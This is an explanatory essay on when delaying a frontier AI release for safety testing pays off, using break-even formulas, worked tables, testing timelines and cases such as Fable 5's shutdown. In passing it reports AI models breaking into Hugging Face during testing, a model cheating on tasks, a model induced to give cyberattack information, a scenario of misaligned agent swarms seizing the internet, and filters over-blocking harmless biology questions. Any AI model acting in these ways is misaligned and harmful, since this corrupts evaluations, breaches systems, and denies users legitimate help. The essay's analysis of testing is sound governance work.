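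A harm of $200 billion is at the low end of the damage described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which he thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability and was not describing the risk of releasing any particular model.

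For smaller harms, a delay must reduce the probability by much more to justify its cost. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic treats $1 billion of financial damage as catastrophic, along with any incident that kills more than 50 people. The table shows the break-even fall in probability, in percentage points, for three sizes of harm.

| Cost of one week | $1 billion harm | $200 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
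|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (middle estimate for GPT-5) | 1.5 | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |
| $100 million | 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| $600 million (high estimate for Anthropic) | 60 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

One week of work may lower the risk of several kinds of harm, in which case you add up the benefits.

Δp should count only harm that the extra week would prevent. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, holding this one back may change little. Keeping a model from customers also doesn't stop it from causing harm while the company tests or uses it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important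 barrier for harm". A delay reduces that risk only if the company uses the time to improve its security or the model's behavior.

### The company's break-even and society's

A company acting in its own interest has a reason to count only the harm it would bear itself. Suppose it would bear 5% of a $200 billion harm through liability, lost customers and a damaged reputation. It would then stand to lose $10 billion, and to break even, a delay would have to reduce the probability of the harm by 1 percentage point instead of 0.05 points.

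Society's costs are different too. Customers lose a week of use, while some of the profit the company loses goes to its rivals. The two rules are:

Company: Δp × aH > c

Society: Δp × H > c + u − r

Here a is the share of the harm that the company bears, u is what customers lose by waiting, beyond the price they would have paid, and r is the extra profit that rivals make. If u is $150 million and r is $60 million, a week's delay costs society $190 million, and society breaks even if the delay lowers the risk by 0.095 percentage points. If the delay would lower the risk by more than that but by less than 1 point, the company gains by releasing and society loses. If the company bears more than about 53% of the harm, it would instead sometimes wait too long, because it ignores most of what its customers lose.

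It is easy to overestimate u. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had converted a huge codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But Stripe wouldn't have lost two months of labor if the launch had been a week later, because it could have used an older model, or waited the week and still saved the two months.

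Liability makes a company bear more of the harm it causes, but probably not enough. In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI laws. But he thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it no added reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

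Lost sales and trust can hurt a company much faster than a lawsuit. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon got it to provide information about conducting a cyberattack, and that on June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside and outside the country. Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. Customers got it back on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

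Anthropic therefore lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales. Assuming steady sales, a week of extra work before the launch would have paid for itself in sales alone if it cut the chance of such a shutdown by 37 percentage points (7 ÷ 19). It's unclear whether a week would have helped, since Anthropic contends that other capable models could have found the same vulnerability.

The shutdown also threatened Anthropic's plans to go public. Fortune (2026) suggested that the shutdown could make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic, which had recently been valued at $965 billion. A 1% fall in that value would have been nearly $10 billion, about as much as the whole private loss in the example above. Any damage seems to have been temporary, because Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion by November.

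### When another week stops paying

Each extra week of work usually reduces risk by less than the week before, because testers try the most promising checks first and the remaining flaws are harder to find. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion in harm, and each week of work removes 30% of the remaining risk. A week of delay costs $100 million.

| Week | Risk at the start | Fall during the week (percentage points) | Value of the fall | Total benefit minus cost so far |
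|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.150 | $300 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.105 | $210 million | $310 million |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.074 | $147 million | $357 million |
| 4 | 0.17% | 0.051 | $103 million | $360 million |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.036 | $72 million | $332 million |
| 6 | 0.08% | 0.025 | $50 million | $282 million |

After the fourth week, each further week of waiting costs more than it is worth. If the cost also fell by 5% a week, as it would when a model's advantage shrinks over time even before release, the fifth week would cost $81 million, still more than the $72 million it is worth. If each week cost a steady $200 million, the company should stop waiting after two weeks. A company that bears only 5% of the harm wouldn't wait at all, because the first week is worth only $15 million to it.

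After four weeks, the remaining risk of 0.12% amounts to $240 million of expected harm. The break-even rule shows only that a fifth week wouldn't reduce that harm by enough to justify the cost of the delay. Releasing the model at all is a separate decision that depends on whether its total value exceeds the remaining harm. OpenAI faced that decision with GPT-6.1 Astra and chose not to release it.

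Later weeks of delay can bring more benefit than the first. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, and they discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months, according to people cited by TechBriefly (2025). New tests also take time to build. Suppose testers need two weeks to build a test, and running it in the third week would remove $500 million of expected harm. Each of the first two weeks fails the break-even rule on its own, but the full three-week delay is well worth its $300 million cost. A company should therefore compare the total costs and benefits of delays of different lengths, then update the comparison as results come in.

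A week of testing lowers the risk only if the company acts on the results. OpenAI did so before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent tries to get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

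A week of delay can also produce more safety work if more people are doing it. When Anthropic announced its training delay, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei writes in his September essay that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

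### How long testing takes

Outside testers now usually get between a few days and four weeks with a frontier model before its release. Most of the times below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them from testers' reports and from system cards, which are the safety reports companies publish with their models. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The last row uses SecureBio's dates.

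| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
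| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

These are only the cases with published times, so they may not be typical, but other evidence points the same way. Outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. Companies' own tests can take longer. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

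Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most serious risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

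Extending testing from eight days to 20 business days adds nearly three weeks. If the release had to wait for all of it, at $100 million a week, the extra testing would cost about $290 million. To justify that cost, it would need to lower the probability of a $200 billion harm by about 0.14 percentage points.

A developer may be able to get some of the same benefit without a delay. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. Raising those limits would let them run more tests in the same week, probably for far less than $100 million. For some problems, though, better methods would help more than extra time or computing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on tasks so often that its measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

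### Ways to lower the cost

**Testing during training** lets developers do much of the safety work before the planned release date. Anthropic evaluates snapshots of its models as they train, and it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. Early tests can also catch a model that might cause harm inside the company. But the final model may behave differently, so testers have to repeat the important tests on it. SecureBio's first result for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was badly out of date by launch. Testers may also miss something until late. Near the end of its Mythos Preview evaluation, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

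**Releasing to selected customers first** brings in some revenue and gives others time to prepare. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but limited access to about 50 organizations, for cybersecurity work under a program called Project Glasswing. It did this largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the restriction. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

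By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Nobody outside the company knows how much those nine weeks of general sales would have been worth, but its total revenue still more than doubled that quarter.

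Restricted access also leaves out many people who could use the model for good. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will eventually need such tools to defend their software, but it had approved about 200 organizations. The head start is also temporary, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the restriction helps only to the extent that software makers repair their products in time.

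A staged release can be much shorter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organizations got the model first, and all paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. A delay this short costs little revenue but leaves little time to notice or fix a problem.

**Withholding only the riskiest functions** lets a company sell the rest of the model immediately. Fable 5 came with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a new model adds $100 million of gross profit a week and the company loses 5% of that, the classifiers cost $5 million a week. Running them for 20 weeks would then cost as much as delaying the whole model by one week.

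That estimate is crude, because the affected customers may be unusually valuable and may leave. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first, since it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. After Fable 5 returned in July with tighter filters, some users complained that it censored basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. People can also get around the filters and regain the functions the company meant to withhold.

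**Delaying research use** is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can control it. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The company can sell the model in the meantime, so the cost comes later, when the next release is delayed. In the earlier example, researchers using the old model worked at 80% of the speed they would reach with the new one. On that assumption, a 14-day wait sets research back by about three days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back by 12 to 18 days. Delaying research use does not stop customers from misusing the model.

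### When the company supplies the estimate

A company that wants to release a model can make a delay look expensive without misstating any facts. Estimates of the cost of a one-week delay at Anthropic range from $44 million to $603 million, depending on whether later releases also slip and how much of the company's growth requires new models. For a harm of $200 billion, using the highest estimate instead of the lowest raises the break-even fall in the probability of harm from 0.022 to 0.30 percentage points. Counting all of Anthropic's weekly revenue as lost would raise it to 0.65 points.

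Claims without numbers are even harder to check. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (*Suspension directives of Fable and Mythos 5 by the US regime*, 2026). Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July after a government-required preview. The warning did not help predict the cost of meeting the government's demands, though it may still have been right about the standard as first applied, because the government lifted the restrictions only after Anthropic added safeguards.

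A company that wants credit for its caution can be biased in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's record is as consistent as Amodei suggests. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

Companies can influence the evidence about benefits as well. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Testers also depend on companies for access, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that they therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. A company could both supply the figure for a delay's cost and shape the public evidence of what the delay would achieve.

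An outside reviewer should ask for the sales forecasts the company made before anyone proposed a delay, its gross margin on the affected sales, and its planned dates for later releases. The reviewer can then recalculate the cost under several assumptions and compare the results with what the company has told investors. If the company told investors that a six-week delay wouldn't materially affect its revenue, it would have to explain why a regulator should treat a one-week delay as a serious loss.
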